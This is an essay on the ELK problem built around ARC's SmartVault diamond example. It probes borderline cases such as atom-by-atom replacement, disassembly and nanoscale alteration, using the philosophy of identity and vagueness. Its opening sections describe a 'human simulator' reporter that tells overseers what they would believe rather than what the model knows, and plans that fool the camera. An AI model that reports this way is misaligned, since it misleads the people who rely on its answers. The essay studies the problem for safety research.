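# Is the diamond still in the vault? Borderline cases in eliciting latent knowledge

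## The vault, the reporter and the question it is asked

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an artificial intelligence (AI) system to report what it knows, including facts that the people questioning it cannot check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an organisation that studies how to keep powerful AI systems working towards what people want. In their main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and the owner wants to know whether the diamond is still there. They regard facts of this sort as "not philosophically fraught or particularly difficult to talk about".

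That is surely right for a theft or a glass fake, but less obviously right if someone has replaced the diamond's atoms over many years, or has taken the stone apart and put it back together. A person could then know everything that happened and still hesitate over the answer. How much this matters for ELK depends on what ARC asked of an honest AI system and on what the owner's question means.

### The SmartVault

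ARC's imaginary SmartVault is a building full of sensors and actuators (moving parts that can trap or stop a robber). The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate all the actuators well enough to stop a clever thief, so she has an AI system operate them.

The core of that system is the predictor, which takes what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People judge how good the forecast videos look, and another model learns to imitate their judgments. A search procedure then goes through many action sequences and picks one whose forecast video scores well. People don't need to understand the actions, and they can't understand the more complicated ones.

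The search rewards videos that look good, so a plan that leaves a fake on the pedestal, or puts a picture of the diamond in front of the lens, can score as well as one that stops the thief. More cameras would help up to a point, but Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even in the worst case, and they think it is dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

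ARC looks for help inside the predictor. Suppose a robber is about to tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond, and the predictor correctly forecasts that image. The calculation behind the forecast must take the tampering into account somewhere, and in this sense the predictor "knows" about it. ARC has no formal definition of knowledge and relies on examples where the word seems plainly right.

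The reporter is meant to reveal this knowledge by answering questions in ordinary language. It is a second output of the same network, so it shares the predictor's internal calculations. If its answers were honest, the owner could reject any plan for which the answer to "Is the diamond still in the vault?" was no, even if she didn't understand how the theft worked.

The obvious way to train a reporter is to start with easy situations. A weak AI runs the vault, any tampering is clumsy enough for people to spot, and the reporter learns to match people's answers. The hope is that the reporter will also answer honestly in situations people cannot follow. ARC objects that two very different reporters would pass this training equally well.

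Christiano and colleagues describe two possible reporters by supposing that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which the probability of each depends on the ones feeding into it. The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The human's net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" or "inside a robber's pack". One reporter, the direct translator, searches the predictor's points for the diamond and sets the human's variable to match. The other, the human simulator, uses only the actions and the video to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

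Training cannot separate the direct translator from the human simulator. Let *z* be the predictor's internal state, *v* the video and *a* the actions. The direct translator answers *T(z)*, and the human simulator answers *H(v, a)*, the same answer a human labeller gives. Training penalises a reporter for each departure from the labels, and the total penalty is its loss. The human simulator matches every label by construction. The direct translator matches them too, because the trainers picked situations in which people can see what happened, and in those situations *T(z)* = *H(v, a)*. Both reporters therefore have zero loss.

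If a stronger AI system runs the vault, and its plan feeds the camera a recording of the diamond while a thief carries the real one away, *T(z)* is "no" and *H(v, a)* is "yes". The problem gets worse if people mislabel some training examples, because the human simulator reproduces their mistakes and achieves a lower loss than the honest reporter.

This remains an open problem, and ARC's two terms are still used, for instance in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a proposal for training language models under varying standards of oversight. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalised part of ARC's worry as theorems about agents that perform optimally however their circumstances shift. They prove that such an agent will end up simulating the evaluator if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn. If the evaluator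 makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that looks only at behaviour may still produce an agent that simulates the evaluator. This result does not rule out methods that examine the model's internals.

### Hidden cases and borderline cases

The recording fed to the camera creates a hidden case, in which the question has a clear answer that the human cannot see. In a borderline case, someone who knew every physical detail could still be unsure whether the word or sentence applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness gives the example of a man 1.8 metres tall, who is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. Neither measuring him more exactly nor thinking further about the concept will settle whether he is tall, so the entry calls borderline cases "inquiry resistant".

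People often meet cases that only look borderline. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of a mother who wants to know whether her son is obese. A numerical test with a cut-off at 30 is inconclusive for some children, so she turns to a chart of weight for height, which is not entirely decisive either. The boy is an absolute borderline case only if no possible method could settle the question. In that case, one begins to suspect that the uncertainty comes from the concept of obesity and has little to do with the tests.

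A case is borderline when even someone who had watched what happened would hesitate to say whether the diamond is still in the vault. It is not enough that the owner has no way of finding out. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center's rules for a contest, includes a hard situation in which no later action can reveal the tampering, because a convincing simulation has replaced the camera and the actuators. The owner could investigate for the rest of her life and learn nothing, but anyone who had watched the thief would know whether he has the diamond, so the case is permanently hidden but not borderline.

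ARC built this distinction into its research method. Christiano and colleagues describe the work as a game in which a "builder" proposes a way to train a reporter and a "breaker" looks for a counterexample, a possible situation in which the training would go wrong. A valid counterexample must meet three conditions. First, the model must understand the question, and it meets this condition if it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the terms mean. Second, its answer must be unambiguously wrong, which usually means that the question is about something concrete that people can easily understand. Third, the model must know better. The most likely sign of this is that it correctly predicts the observable effects of an event but answers that the event did not happen.

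For an answer to be unambiguously wrong, the situation must also be a central example of, say, tampering or robbery. Quickly swapping the diamond for a fake is a central example, but ARC says that replacing its atoms one by one with new carbon atoms over many years is not. People do not need to be able to follow the events, which may involve physics that nobody understands, as long as they understand perfectly well what it means for the diamond not to be in the room.

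ARC calls the resulting goal narrow elicitation. It means getting correct answers to questions that already make sense to the human and whose right answers would be clear to anyone who knew what had really happened. It excludes cases that depend on how a word is defined, as well as the task of explaining new concepts to people. Christiano and colleagues also phrase the requirement as a prohibition, under which the trained model must not give an answer *A* that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than some other answer *A′*. One sign they give that a model knows this is that *A* and *A′* are very different. If both are estimates of a quantity, for example, the gap between them should be large compared with any ambiguity in how people define the quantity.

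In a true borderline case, a reporter could answer yes or no without breaking any rule, because neither answer is clearly worse. ARC accepts this and argues that safety may not require correct answers in such cases. Restricting the problem to clear cases makes good sense as a way of organising research. The human simulator fails on plain thefts, and there is little point in worrying about half-replaced diamonds before someone has solved that problem.

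Setting borderline cases aside still leaves open what an honest answer to one would be, and later attempts to make ELK precise leave the same gap. Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the value of a variable *Y* that the agent considers most probable given what it has observed. This works well for a hidden case, where *Y* has a value and the agent may be more or less sure of it. But the definition assumes that the question refers to one variable and that the humans and the agent both include it in their models of the world. Friedl and colleagues list this among their limitations and ask what honesty could mean when a question concerns a variable that matches nothing in the agent's model.

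### Three questions in one

In ARC's illustration, the value of the human variable "where the diamond is" can only be a place. This presupposes that there is one diamond and that it is the same one throughout. Christiano and colleagues say in a footnote that a realistic human model would be richer, since there is not always a single diamond whose location is in doubt. In another footnote, they admit that they cannot precisely specify what the translation between the two nets should do, or even explain why we should expect it to exist.

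"Is the diamond still in the vault?" is therefore about more than location. For any object that might be the one the owner means, we can ask whether it is a diamond (kind), whether it is the same stone she locked up (identity), and whether it is inside the vault (place). The word "still" introduces the question of identity. If *d* is the stone she locked up, the full answer is yes only if there is some object *x* such that *x* is a diamond, *x* = *d*, and *x* is in the vault. Even in an ordinary theft, some of these conditions can hold while others fail.

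| What happened | Object in question | A diamond? | The same stone? | In the vault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Stone on the pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took the diamond and faked the video | Stone in the thief's pack | Yes | Yes | No |
| A thief left a glass fake | Object on the pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| A thief left another real diamond | Stone on the pedestal | Yes | No | Yes |

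None of these four cases is borderline, and all of them could look the same on camera. The wording of the question still matters, because an owner who asked only whether there was a diamond in the vault would get a truthful yes in the last case even though her own diamond was gone.

That case depends on a distinction between two senses of "the same". Numerical identity is being one and the same thing, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity*, it can hold only between a thing and itself. Qualitative identity is sharing properties. It comes in degrees, so two poodles have more of it than a poodle and a Great Dane. From here on, "qualitative identity" means the fullest degree, exact likeness, as between two perfect copies. A camera can detect only visible likeness.

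Likeness does not settle numerical identity. By Leibniz's Law, if *a* and *b* are one thing, then whatever is true of *a* is true of *b*. Suppose the stone now on the pedestal was in a jeweller's shop yesterday, while the owner's stone was in the vault. Because they were in different places yesterday, they are two stones, however closely they match. Conversely, a diamond scratched overnight is no longer exactly like the diamond of the day before, yet almost anyone would call it the same stone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* (2005) treats this as the ordinary form of change, in which one thing has different properties at different times.

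The table leaves out the case of an object that is no longer a diamond but is still the thing the owner locked up. Whether this case is possible depends on what sort of concept "diamond" is. Some philosophers distinguish phase sortals from substance sortals. A phase sortal is a concept like "child", which can stop applying to a thing while the thing continues to exist. A substance sortal applies to a thing for as long as it exists. If "diamond" is a phase sortal, the owner's stone could stop being a diamond and still be on the pedestal. If it is a substance sortal, the stone would cease to exist when it stopped being a diamond, so answering no to the question of kind would require answering no to the question of identity.

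Some philosophers also hold that "Is it the same?" is incomplete until one adds "the same what?". Peter Geach went further and held that the answer can depend on the kind of thing named, so that *a* might be the same *F* as *b* but not the same *G*. On his view, someone could in principle say "the same lump of carbon, but not the same diamond" without contradiction. Others agree that the question always needs a kind, but deny that the answer can vary with it.

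The harder cases mostly raise doubts about identity and kind. Replacing the atoms one by one, making a perfect copy or exchanging particles makes it unclear whether the object is the same one. Changes at the nanoscale make it unclear whether it is still a diamond. Taking the diamond apart raises both doubts, since a heap of loose carbon atoms is hardly a diamond. Place causes little trouble of its own once it is clear which object the owner is asking about.

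## Replacing the diamond atom by atom

In a footnote, ARC contrasts a thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake with one who spends years replacing its atoms with new carbon. Christiano and colleagues still count the slow replacement as undetectable robbery, but not as a central example of it.

The quick thief takes what is clearly the owner's stone and leaves a fake, so the vault no longer contains a diamond. The slow thief puts new carbon atoms in the old arrangement, so a real diamond with the same size, cut and flaws stays on the pedestal throughout. The only doubt is whether it is still the same diamond. If the slow thief lets the atoms go as he removes them, he also has no stone to give back.

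### One atom at a time

A one-carat diamond weighs 0.2 grams. Twelve grams of carbon contain about 6 × 10²³ atoms, so the stone contains about (0.2 ÷ 12) × 6 × 10²³, or 10²² atoms. A thief who replaced one atom a second would need about 3 × 10¹⁴ years, more than twenty thousand times the age of the universe. To finish in ten years, or about 3 × 10⁸ seconds, he would have to replace roughly 3 × 10¹³ atoms every second. At that rate, he would replace less than 0.03 per cent of the stone each day, or about a twentieth of a milligram.

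Suppose for now that exchanging one carbon atom for another exactly like it makes a physical difference. Let *d*₀ be the stone the owner locked up and *dₙ* the stone on the pedestal after *n* replacements. It seems that *dₙ* = *dₙ*₊₁ for every *n*, because replacing one atom in 10²² is too small a change to turn one stone into another. An owner who denied this would have to say that she lost her diamond whenever a speck came off it.

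Identity is also transitive, so if *a* = *b* and *b* = *c*, then *a* = *c*. This follows from Leibniz's Law, because being identical with *c* is true of *b* and so must be true of *a*. If we apply transitivity 10²² times, we conclude that the stone on the pedestal after ten years is the one the owner locked up, although it contains none of the same atoms.

This is not yet a contradiction, since most people would say that a river stays the same river while all its water changes. But some may think that stones are different, and that a stone with none of its original matter must be another stone. They have to say which of the 10²² replacements destroyed the owner's diamond, or use a theory of vagueness to explain why there doesn't have to be one that did.

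Human labellers could easily be inconsistent in the same way. Someone who inspected the stone every morning for ten years, knowing what the thief had done overnight, would probably say each time that it was the same stone as the day before. On the last day, they might well deny that it was the stone from ten years ago. No reporter could match all those labels and also treat identity as transitive.

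### The robber keeps the atoms

The puzzle is ancient. In a passage that appears in *The Ship of Theseus*, Plutarch says that the Athenians preserved Theseus's ship by replacing planks with stronger timber as they decayed, and that philosophers disagreed about whether it was still the same ship. In *Elements of Philosophy* (1655), Thomas Hobbes added a man who keeps the old planks and reassembles them in the same order. Hobbes argued that if having the same form were enough to make something the same ship, both ships would be numerically the same as the original, "which is absurd".

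Suppose the robber keeps every atom he removes and, after ten years, reassembles them in their old arrangement. The stone on the pedestal has an unbroken history in the vault, while the robber's stone has all the original carbon. They cannot both be the owner's diamond, because by transitivity they would be the same stone, and they are in different places.

If the robber's stone is the original, this is an ordinary theft, with the diamond in his house and a substitute in the vault. If the original is the one on the pedestal, he has spent ten years making a second diamond out of her discarded carbon. The camera shows the same picture either way, and even knowing everything he did would not settle which stone is the original.

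Hobbes thought that whether something is still the same thing depends on the name we use for it. Some names refer to matter, so the water in a cloud is the same water that was in the sea. Others refer to a source of motion or activity, so a river is the same river as long as it flows from the same spring. He thought "ship" means matter shaped in a certain way, so a ship with none of its old matter is a different ship.

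A diamond fits that description at least as well, since it is carbon in a particular arrangement. On Hobbes's view, then, the reporter should answer no once the last atom has been replaced, and the robber's stone is the better candidate for the original diamond. Halfway through, the stone on the pedestal would be "partly the same, and partly not the same". This does not answer the owner's yes-or-no question, and numerical identity does not come in degrees.

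### Three theories of persistence

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm took the stricter view that nothing can lose a part and remain the same thing in the "strict and philosophical" sense. In a passage that Alvin Plantinga quotes in *Mereological Essentialism*, Chisholm imagines a table improvised from a stump and a board. Someone could make a very similar table with a different board, but making precisely that table requires that stump and that board. On his view, the owner's diamond would cease to exist with the first replacement, about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ seconds after the thief began.

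Chisholm also allowed for a "loose and popular" sense of identity, in which a succession of strictly different objects stands in for one lasting object. The diamond's owner presumably uses this loose sense, so a reporter following Chisholm should tell her that the diamond is still there. The robber's stone complicates this because it has all the original parts. Whether it is strictly the original diamond depends on whether a mass of matter can survive being scattered, and Chisholm changed his mind about that over the years.

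The strict sense is useless for guarding a vault, since the reporter would have to announce a loss whenever an atom came off the stone. The reporter therefore has to use the loose sense, but the encyclopedia's entry notes that Chisholm has trouble saying which successions count. He regarded them as logical constructions rather than real objects, and we need ordinary words for kinds of thing, such as "cup", to pick them out. We could treat the successive stones on the pedestal as one succession, but we could also form one by following the carbon out of the vault and into the robber's house. Chisholm doesn't explain why only the first should be called a "diamond".

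The British philosopher David Wiggins holds that identity always depends on a kind, but he rejects Geach's view that things can be the same under one kind and different under another. *Sameness and Substance Renewed*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of his book of that name, explains that he thought grasping the concept of a kind means knowing what changes a thing of that kind can survive. Wiggins also distinguished an object from its material, so that bronze makes up a statue without being identical to it. In the same way, he could say that the vault holds the same diamond made of different carbon. The reporter should answer yes, provided that diamonds are the kind of thing that can survive a gradual change of matter.

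Wiggins added a rule, "Only *a* and *b*", that whether *a* is *b* cannot depend on any third object. He meant it to rule out theories like Robert Nozick's, on which the original is whichever later candidate is most closely continuous with it. If matter counted for more than an unbroken history, such a theory would let the robber remove the owner's diamond from the vault by reassembling its old carbon atoms in a shed miles away. Wiggins's rule blocks this, but it also means he has to deny that diamonds can survive both gradual replacement and being rebuilt from their old atoms. If they could survive both, each stone would count as the original regardless of the other, which is the absurdity Hobbes described.

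The concept of a diamond doesn't seem to give him a way to decide which to deny. In *Sameness and Substance Renewed*, Wiggins treats natural kinds and artefacts separately. According to the review, his kinds for living things come with a characteristic activity and his kinds for artefacts with a function. A diamond has no activity like the kind that keeps an animal alive. If its function is to be admired or to hold its value, another good diamond would serve just as well, yet quickly swapping it for one is plainly theft.

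Treating the diamond as a mere lump of carbon suggests that it goes where its matter goes, which favours answering no. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Substance* describes an objection from Michael Ayers, who complained that Wiggins groups bars of soap with pools of water and so neglects how real bodies hold together. If we instead follow the solid body on the pedestal, the answer is yes again.

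Four-dimensionalists, among them David Lewis and Theodore Sider, avoid having to choose between the two stones. On Lewis's version, an object has parts in time as well as in space. One object consists of the diamond before the robbery and the stone now on the pedestal, and another consists of the diamond before the robbery and the robber's stone. They are different objects that share their early parts, like two roads that run together before a fork, so transitivity leads to no contradiction. The reporter's answer should depend on which object the owner means by "my diamond".

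The review prefers Lewis's account of how such words get their meaning to Wiggins's. On Lewis's account, countless objects of this sort exist, and our interests and linguistic habits determine which ones we talk about. In familiar situations, those habits commit everyone to the same answer. In new situations, they may not favour any particular object, and then people disagree. This seems right about the diamond, since nobody has ever had a practical reason to decide whether a gem is still the same gem after someone replaces its atoms. This is a problem for ELK because the reporter could have the whole history of both stones, and the owner's language might still not determine which answer it should give.

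Lewis's version also has an awkward consequence. If the robber is going to build his stone, two diamonds were sharing the pedestal from the start. Sider avoids this by taking our words to refer to momentary stages. There is only one diamond now, and it "will be" a later stone if the two stages are related in the right way. But one stage can be related in that way to two later ones. The SmartVault's owner asks about a forecast, before the vault acts. On Sider's view, she could get a true yes both when she asks whether her diamond will be in the vault in ten years and when she asks whether it will be in the robber's house.

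### What people say about a rebuilt boat

Lewis's account implies that people who know all the facts should disagree about Hobbes's ships. Rose, Machery and colleagues (2020), in *The Ship of Theseus Puzzle*, put a similar case to 2,722 people in 22 locations, using translations into 17 languages. In their story, John built a rowboat called Drifter thirty years ago and has since replaced every plank. Last month he used the old planks to build a second boat to the same plans. Two friends want to borrow Drifter. Suzy thinks it is the repaired boat, because the new planks are just the result of normal maintenance, while Andy thinks it is the boat made of the old planks. Participants had to side with one of them and rate their certainty from 0 to 100 per cent.

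The researchers excluded 296 people who had misunderstood which boat had the original planks. Of the remaining 2,426, 64 per cent chose the repaired boat and 36 per cent chose the one rebuilt from the original planks. In Italy 82 per cent chose the repaired boat, but in Mongolia only half did. Among the Nasa people of Colombia, 71 per cent chose the rebuilt boat. Most Bedouin participants in Israel did too, though there were only 38 of them and the result could be due to chance. Average certainty was about 79 per cent whichever boat people chose.

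That combination of confidence and disagreement is awkward for training a reporter, because human judges would supply the labels. ARC's simplest training strategy uses only questions on which people are very confident of the right answer. Asking each labeller how sure she is would not reliably screen out a case like this one, but comparing different labellers' answers would. If the trainers instead pooled the answers and used a standard loss for yes-or-no questions, the reporter would do best by giving "yes" a probability of 0.64. The owner could easily misread that as a 36 per cent chance of an ordinary theft.

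More careful labellers might not help either. Participants with the lowest score on a test of reflective thinking chose the repaired boat 76 per cent of the time, while those with the highest score were more evenly divided, choosing it 58 per cent of the time.

Philosophers disagree about what the results show. Wiggins had called the case "irreclaimably paradoxical", while Brian Smart thought the answer was obviously the repaired ship. Rose and colleagues reject both views. They conclude that people everywhere judge by both continuity of form and continuity of matter, feel drawn to both, and settle the conflict by giving them different weights. Marta Campdelacreu and colleagues, in *How to Test the Ship of Theseus* (2020), reply that the tests provide no evidence on whether the puzzle is genuine. According to *Two Ships of Theseus*, their objection is that the data show disagreement between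 people but don't show that any one person is torn.

The objection is a good one, and it matters for the reporter. If people have settled but different concepts of sameness, the reporter could find out which one the owner has and answer her correctly, but this won't work if she feels both pulls herself. A forced choice between Suzy and Andy cannot distinguish these cases. It also left out the answers "both" and "neither", each of which some philosophers have defended.

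I am also unsure how far the figures for boats apply to diamonds. In the story, Suzy bases her argument on the fact that wooden boats need new planks. Nobody maintains a diamond by replacing its carbon, and a thief's secret replacement isn't maintenance, so I expect fewer people would say that the stone on the pedestal is the original.

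## Taking the diamond apart, and putting it back together

The slow thief replaced each carbon atom he took out with a new one. Suppose instead that he only takes atoms away. Eventually the pedestal will be empty and the owner will have lost her diamond, but it is hard to say when she lost it. Or suppose he takes the whole stone apart inside the vault and then rebuilds it with every atom in its old place. There is a diamond on the pedestal again, but it is hard to say whether it is hers or a new one.

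Nobody can yet take a diamond apart atom by atom or put it back together. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, describes a speculative method in which a tiny tool bonds to a carbon atom at the edge of a diamond and pulls it out of the crystal. He assumes five arm movements per atom and a million movements a second, so one arm would need about 1.6 billion years to dismantle a one-carat stone. Finishing in ten years would take about 160 million arms. Energy would not be an obstacle, because at the energy per atom that Freitas quotes, detaching all 10²² atoms would take about 18 kilojoules, which a two-kilowatt kettle uses in nine seconds.

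### One atom fewer

The thief who only removes atoms raises an ancient puzzle, the sorites, named after the Greek word for a heap. Applied to the diamond, it goes like this:

1. The stone on the pedestal, with its 10²² atoms, is a diamond.
2. Removing one atom never turns a diamond into something that is not a diamond.
3. Therefore, a single carbon atom is a diamond.

Let *D(n)* mean that what is left is a diamond when *n* atoms remain. The second premise implies that if *D(n)* is true, so is *D(n − 1)*. If we start from *D*(10²²) and repeat that step just under 10²² times, we reach *D*(1). But a single carbon atom is not a diamond, so we must reject at least one of the premises.

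Most people would reject the second premise. The American philosopher Peter Unger rejected the first in *There are no ordinary things* (1979), whose title is his conclusion. Grim, in *Taking Sorites Arguments Seriously*, quotes a version in which Unger uses swizzle sticks (drink stirrers) as the example. Its three claims cannot all be true: there is at least one swizzle stick; any swizzle stick consists of more than one atom, but only a finite number; and taking away an atom or a few, "in a manner most innocuous and favorable", never makes the difference between there being a swizzle stick and there not being one. Unger accepts the last two claims and concludes that there are no swizzle sticks.

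The condition that removals be innocuous matters because taking an atom from a thin neck of the stick might snap it in two. The argument needs only one innocuous removal at each stage, and a diamond thief could always take an atom from a corner.

The same reasoning implies that there are no stones, tables or people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinary Objects* calls philosophers who believe in few such things "eliminativists". An eliminativist reporter would tell the owner that there was no diamond in the vault on the day she locked it, and would give the same answer afterward whether or not anyone had robbed her.

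The usual objection is that we have far better reason to believe that diamonds exist than to believe the second premise. That premise covers 10²² removals, and we can be almost sure about each without being sure about them all. In a lottery with 10²² tickets and one winner, we can be almost certain that any given ticket will lose, although we know one will win.

But rejecting the premise seems to require a particular atom whose removal ends the diamond's existence. Unger thought that only some kind of miracle could block the argument. *Nostalgia for the ordinary* (1979), a reply to him, argues that we don't need a miracle if we give up the principle that every statement has a truth value. At some stages of the removal, "this is a diamond" might be neither true nor false. Then no single removal would have to take us from a true statement to a false one. Some theories of vagueness develop this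 idea in detail.

### Looking for a boundary in chemistry

Unger hoped that people would replace vague words with precise ones. Grim also quotes the philosopher W. V. Quine, who suggested simply stipulating how few grains a heap can contain. With diamonds, chemistry might offer something less arbitrary. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* discusses how to give an AI system the goal of making diamonds, and measures the amount of diamond by counting the carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. (A covalent bond is one in which atoms share electrons.)

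This works well for a gemstone. The atoms on its surface don't have four carbon neighbours, but they are fewer than one in a million. It works less well for very small things:

- **Neopentane** has five carbon atoms, one of which bonds to the other four. By this measure it contains one atom's worth of diamond, although it boils at about 10°C and nobody would set it in a ring.
- **Adamantane** has ten carbon atoms in the same arrangement as a tiny cage cut from a diamond crystal, with hydrogen atoms around the outside. Chemists call it a diamondoid, but none of its carbon atoms bonds to four others, so it contains no diamond at all by this measure.
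- **Nanodiamonds** are particles often about five nanometres across, and chemists do call them diamond. Using Freitas's figure of 176 atoms per cubic nanometre, a round one contains about 11,500 atoms.

So chemists' usage leaves a wide gap between a molecule with ten carbon atoms and a particle with thousands. We can find exactly where any object falls in that range by counting its bonds, but the count doesn't determine where diamond begins.

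A chemist could stipulate that a diamond must contain at least, say, a thousand carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours. Grim argues that this doesn't help anyone who accepts Unger's reasoning. Anything that met the definition would presumably still be a diamond in the ordinary sense, so if there are no ordinary diamonds, nothing meets the definition. Grim presents this as an unwelcome consequence of taking the sorites seriously, and one that is easy to miss. It also looks like a good reason not to accept Unger's conclusion, since a chemist could count the atoms in a stone and find that it met the definition. Unger could deny that meeting the definition is enough to make something an ordinary diamond, but that is hard to believe of a one-carat stone.

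For everyone else, a stipulated minimum is harmless, but where to set it depends on why we are asking. Arbital makes the related point that, for things people value, redefining a category in terms of smaller parts can settle cases nobody had considered. A chemist may care whether a particle has a diamond's crystal structure, but the vault's owner cares about her stone. If the thief left only a nanodiamond, about a billionth of a billionth of the stone, she could rightly say that he had stolen her diamond, even though a chemist could still find some diamond on the pedestal. She would begin to doubt much earlier that her diamond was still there, perhaps when a third or a half of it was missing.

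Other endings are clear. If the vault's AI burns the stone in a sealed room with plenty of oxygen, the 0.2 grams of carbon become about 0.73 grams of carbon dioxide, in which each carbon atom is bonded to two oxygen atoms and no other carbon. The diamond is gone, even though all its atoms are still in the vault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Aristotle distinguished changes that a thing survives, such as painting a house, from those that destroy it, such as burning the house to ashes. It may have been unclear at some point during the fire whether any diamond was left, but that doesn't make the outcome unclear once there is only gas.

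### The watch and the loose atoms

The thief who rebuilds the stone raises a different puzzle, about whether a thing can stop existing and then start again. Philosophers call this intermittent existence, and their usual example is a watch taken apart for cleaning. Merricks (2009), in *The Resurrection of the Body*, asks us to assume that the watch ceases to exist when it is in pieces and comes back when the watchmaker reassembles it. We could instead think that the watch existed throughout, even in pieces, or that the watchmaker has made a new watch from old parts. The last view is hard to take seriously, since no customer collecting her watch would think it was a different one.

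Some philosophers think that gaps in a thing's existence are impossible. According to Smythe's *SpatioTemporal Continuity and Physical Object Identity*, Terence Penelhum found it absurd that a thing could be there throughout the gap "to lose its existence and then regain it". Others say that a thing must have an unbroken path through space and time. Merricks replies that this requirement already assumes that gaps are impossible, so it cannot be used to prove that they are. He thinks that ordinary philosophical argument leaves the question open.

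Smythe tries to keep the requirement of a continuous path while allowing for rebuilt objects. His example is London Bridge, which workmen dismantled and rebuilt in Arizona. The bridge may not have had a continuous path, but its blocks did, and Smythe accepts the continuity of "suitable components" as a substitute. He doesn't think rubble would have been suitable, because nobody could have built an exact replica from it.

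A diamond separated into single atoms has lost much more of its structure than a watch in pieces. Each carbon atom inside the stone has four bonds, each shared with a neighbour, so the thief has to break about 2 × 10²² bonds. A watch's gears and springs keep their shapes, so a watchmaker can see how they fit together, but loose carbon atoms don't show where each one belonged. That information survives only in the thief's records, and Freitas notes that dismantling could go faster if nobody tried to keep records.

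Yet Smythe's reason for ruling out rubble doesn't rule out the atoms, because the thief can rebuild the stone exactly. Smythe considers a slab of ice that someone melts, boils, condenses and refreezes in an airtight container, so that the molecules are the same throughout. He thinks we might well call it the same slab. If we do, we could either count any parts as suitable, provided that nothing annihilates them, or accept the ice as an exception to the rule, and he sees no need to choose between these options.

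It is also hard to say how small the pieces can be. If the thief cut the diamond in half and restored every bond between the halves, most people would probably say that the owner had her stone back. Doing the same with quarters, then eighths, and so on gives another sorites with far fewer steps, since it reaches single atoms after about 73 halvings.

The best-known argument against rebuilding comes from Peter van Inwagen's *The Possibility of Resurrection*. He imagines monks who claim to own a manuscript by St Augustine that burned in 457, and who say that God re-created it the next year. Van Inwagen thinks that even God could only have made a perfect copy, whether or not he used the same matter. The teaching summary *Possibility of resurrection* (2012) has one monk say that God gathered the original atoms and put them back in their old positions.

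According to Merricks, van Inwagen's reason is that a thing's earlier state must cause its later state in the right way. A diamond normally keeps its structure because its bonds hold the atoms in place, but the rebuilt stone has that structure because a thief followed his notes.

This is more persuasive for a manuscript, which is precious because Augustine wrote it, than for a lump of carbon. But a diamond's origin can matter too. Jewellers usually charge more for natural diamonds, which formed underground, than for ones grown in a laboratory. If the rebuilt stone is the owner's, it is natural and may be over a billion years old, but if it is a new stone, the thief made it this week. No test could distinguish the two cases, since every atom is back where it was.

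One of Merricks's objections to reassembly doesn't apply to diamonds. He points out that God could gather the atoms that made up Merricks's body when he was five and reassemble them, but the result would not be Merricks, because he is already somewhere else. A living body constantly exchanges its matter, so having certain atoms can't be what makes it the same body. A diamond left alone keeps nearly all its atoms, so it is more reasonable to think that they matter to whether it is the same diamond.

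Merricks also suggests that some cases of identity over time may have nothing that accounts for them. If the rebuilt diamond were such a case, there would be a true answer about whose stone it was, but someone could know where every atom had been without knowing that answer. A predictor that modelled only the atoms would contain no answer for an honest reporter to translate.

### Before, during and after

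Before the thief breaks the first bond, the owner's diamond is in the vault. Once he has dismantled it and all the carbon is in sealed jars on the floor, there is no diamond in the vault, just as there was none after the fire. Carbon atoms are pieces of a diamond only in the sense that they are pieces of carbon dioxide, so the diamond isn't there "in pieces" as a disassembled watch would be. Whether the vault contains a diamond is unclear at some stages while he is taking it apart, and again while he is building it up.

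Once he has finished, there is a diamond in the vault, and the only doubt is whether it is hers. If a diamond can stop existing and then exist again, hers was absent from the vault while it was disassembled, though it was never anywhere else. It would then be more natural to say that it was in the vault again than that it was still there. An owner who asked only about the end of the plan might never learn of the interruption. In a discussion of *Implications of automated ontology identification*, a commenter calls a diamond that is "molecularly disassembled and reassembled" an ambiguous case, and would let the reporter say so.

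Taking the diamond apart and rebuilding it from the same carbon keeps its matter but interrupts its form, whereas gradual replacement changed its matter and kept its form. If being the same diamond depends on having the same carbon, the owner loses her stone to gradual replacement but gets it back after rebuilding. If it depends on being the same solid body on the pedestal, the stone survives replacement, but there is some reason to deny that it survives being taken apart.

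Saying that the diamond survives both leads back to Hobbes's two ships. Mooney, in *The Possibility of Resurrection by Reassembly*, describes a way out along Nozick's lines, on which the rebuilt stone is the owner's because it has no equally good competitor. As Mooney admits, this means giving up the rule that Wiggins called "Only *a* and *b*". It would also make the reporter's job harder, because even with a complete history of the stone in the vault, the reporter would still have to know whether there was a competitor anywhere else.

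## Altering the diamond at the nanoscale

A thief could also leave the stone on its pedestal and change only its inside. He might add foreign atoms, write marks into the crystal, or embed machines too small to see. Nearly all the original carbon stays in place, so it is almost certainly the same stone. But it may no longer count as a diamond, and even if it does, answering only "yes" when the owner asks whether the diamond is still there may leave out something she needs to know.

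### What diamonds already contain

Pure diamond contains only carbon, but natural diamonds are seldom pure. *Diamond Lattice Defects*, an article from the Gemological Institute of America, explains that other atoms very commonly replace carbon in the crystal, most often nitrogen. Some positions in the crystal are empty, and physicists call these vacancies. More complex defects also occur, such as a nickel atom in a gap surrounded by four nitrogen atoms.

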